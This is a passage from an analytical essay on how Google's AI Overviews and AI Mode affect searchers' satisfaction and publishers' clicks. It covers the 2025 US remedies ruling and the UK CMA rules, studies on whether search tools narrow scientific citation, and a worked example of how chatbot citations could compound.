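Agarwal and Sen found no sign of such a benefit. Participants with and without overviews gave the same average ratings, around 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easily they found it. They also searched about equally often. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that, in Agarwal and Sen's revised paper, people who reached a website stayed just as long and left just as quickly with or without overviews, although Google has argued that AI features send websites fewer but better visits. Radsch, who directs a centre on media and digital governance at the Open Markets Institute, favours stronger rules for Google.

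A survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved per search. Over 95 percent of participants in the two main groups had not noticed any change to Google or were unsure, and people are unlikely to credit a feature with a benefit if they don't notice its removal. The ratings also don't measure whether the information people found was correct or complete. The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement in how people felt about searching, but not a small gain in speed or accuracy.

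AI Mode was harder to overlook, and its users rated Google between 2.9 and 3.2 on the same three questions. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, AI Mode lowered trust and satisfaction, and participants complained about the narrow range of sources and the difficulty of reaching particular websites. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points. This fits Granka's argument that dissatisfied searchers will leave, but these people had used ordinary Google for years and knew what they were missing. Someone who has only used a chatbot would have less to compare it with.

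### A lost click and a missing citation

Agarwal and Sen compared searches with an overview to searches without one. They did not compare the pages that an overview cites with the relevant pages that it leaves out, so their comparison does not separate the effect of not being cited from the loss of clicks to pages that are cited.

Their figures can still give a rough idea of both losses. Take a page that ranks first on 1,000 searches with an overview at the top. It gets about 120 clicks, compared with 230 if there were no overview, so it loses 110. According to Radsch, links inside the overviews account for about 7 percent of the clicks on searches that have one. At 0.37 clicks per search, the figure in the revised paper, that makes

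1,000 × 0.37 × 0.07 ≈ 26 clicks

for all the cited pages together. With eight cited pages, the typical number that Xu and colleagues found, each would get about 3. The page therefore loses 110 clicks because the overview exists, and somewhere between 3 and 26 more if the overview doesn't cite it. The calculation combines averages from different sets of searches, but the two losses are so far apart that more exact figures would probably not reverse their order.

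*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed 900 people for a month, also found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an overview.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a test of how being left out affects a website. The site opted out of Google's AI features to see what they had been contributing, which was an estimated 21 percent of its clicks. Its net loss could be smaller, because it may have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings after opting out. One site without a comparison group is weak evidence, and the effect could be quite different for a site that readers seek out by name.

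Click counts also miss much of the harm an omission does to a person. A conference organiser can learn of a physicist from a chatbot's answer without visiting any website, so a physicist who is left out loses that chance whether or not anyone clicks. Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026) comes closer to measuring this for products. In a usability study, 74 percent of the shortlists that people made with AI Mode came straight from its answers, and 64 percent of participants clicked on nothing. Participants did not consider brands that seldom appeared, but they also passed over unfamiliar brands that appeared often. Citation Labs has a commercial interest in visibility, and an organiser may check a speaker more carefully than a shopper checks a product.

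None of these studies tracked whether scholars left out of AI answers received fewer invitations or citations, or whether their reputations suffered. It is therefore only a plausible guess that lost clicks lead to lost career opportunities.

### The 2025 ruling and what regulators did next

The lack of experiments mattered in court. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, ruled on remedies in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). He declined to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. He had heard "no testimony from a single publisher", and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it".

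Mehta accepted that publishers had a problem. They had little choice but to let Google crawl their pages, because they depended on its search results for visitors. Google's existing opt-out, Google-Extended, did not cover AI Overviews, as PPC Land explains. Mehta's second reason for his decision, quoted by Digiday, was that the proposed remedy fell "well outside the scope" of the case, so better evidence alone might not have changed the result.

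Britain went further on 3 June 2026, when its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The rule obliges Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and refuse its use for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results and explain clearly how it uses their search content in its AI. It has nine months to make all the changes and must publish compliance reports every six months for the first year, according to the CMA. Fortune (2026) reports that a publisher is anyone who puts content online that people in Britain can reach, which would seem to include a physicist with a personal web page.

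Google began testing an opt-out switch for website owners the same month. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no visitors from the AI features but keeps its place in ordinary results. Something Inc., a marketing company, dates the end of the worldwide rollout to 31 August. Owners have little information for this choice because Google's report on AI features shows how often their pages appear but not how many clicks follow, as Search Engine Journal points out.

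An opt-out also does little for a publisher that uses it alone. In the example above, the page that ranks first would lose its 3 to 26 clicks from the overview but would not get back the 110, because Google could write the overview from other pages. The 110 would return only if so many publishers opted out that no overview appeared. Each publisher therefore has a reason to stay in, even if all of them would be better off leaving together. Radsch also doubts that letting publishers opt out one at a time will reverse much of the damage. She reports that authorities in the European Union, Brazil and India are also examining Google's AI search.

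These remedies mostly help publishers that appear in AI answers against their will or without proper credit. The requirement for clear links could turn some uncredited uses into citations. But the British rule, as the CMA describes it, does not require Google to include a relevant source that its system has left out. Websites that opt out are also missing from the answers, and readers may not know this unless Google tells them that some sites have withdrawn.

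### Whether better search tools narrow science

Long before chatbots existed, researchers were asking whether search tools narrow what scientists read. In a 2008 article in *Science*, the sociologist James Evans used a database of 34 million articles to show that as more back issues went online, scientists cited newer articles and fewer different ones, and their citations became more concentrated. Evans suggested that people who browsed printed volumes came across papers they weren't looking for, while online searchers went straight to recent and prominent work.

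Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault disputed this a year later. They studied papers published over more than a century and found that citations had become less concentrated. A larger share of papers received at least one citation, and it took a larger share of papers to account for half of all citations. Evans looked for the effect of putting particular journals online, while his critics measured the overall trend, so online access could have narrowed citations slightly while other changes, such as longer reference lists, widened them more. But if citations became more varied overall, search tools cannot have had the dominant effect that Evans's article was often taken to prove.

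Evans also co-authored a 2026 *Nature* study by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, which examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.6 percent with the adoption of AI, and their engagement with each other's work fell by 22 percent. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards established problems that have plenty of data.

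The study provides little evidence about omission by chatbots, because "AI" there means a research method, such as using machine learning to predict protein structures. A team can use such a method and still find all its literature by hand. Scientists who adopt new methods may also be more productive to begin with. The result does show that a tool can help each person who uses it while narrowing the range of topics they study as a group, and AI search could have the same effect.

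### From visibility to citations to training data

An omission could also make later omissions more likely. If researchers find papers through an AI tool, they cite the scholars it names. Developers then train the next model on text that includes those citations, which makes that model more likely to name the same scholars.

In a hypothetical example, two equally good physicists, A and B, have 55 and 45 citations by chance. Each year, other researchers cite the pair 100 more times. People who know the field make 80 of these citations and divide them equally between A and B. The other 20 come from people who cite whomever a chatbot names. The developer retrains the chatbot every year on the literature to date.

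If the chatbot always names whoever has more citations, A receives 40 + 20 = 60 new citations a year and B receives 40. After five years, A has 55 + 300 = 355 of the 600 citations, or 59 percent. If the chatbot instead names each physicist in proportion to their citations, A receives 40 + 0.55 × 20 = 51 in the first year, and A's share of all citations slowly falls towards one half.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Citations that follow the chatbot | A's share after five years |
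|---|---|---|
| Names each in proportion to citations | 20 of 100 | 51% |
| Always names the more cited | 20 of 100 | 59% |
| Always names the more cited | 50 of 100 | 72% |

With a chatbot that always names the leader, A's share approaches 60 percent in the second row and 75 percent in the third, however small its original lead. The result depends on how much researchers rely on the chatbot and whether it exaggerates existing differences or just repeats them. B could have won if more of the first few citations had gone to it.

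Some evidence supports the separate links in this loop. The Wikipedia experiments show that visibility in an intermediary can increase the use of ideas and the citation of court decisions. Kalhor and Mashhadi found that models retain more information about highly cited researchers, but did not show that the citations were the cause. The remaining link, the share of new citations that depend on which names an AI tool includes, is the most uncertain. That share probably differs between newcomers and specialists, who already know most of the people in their field.
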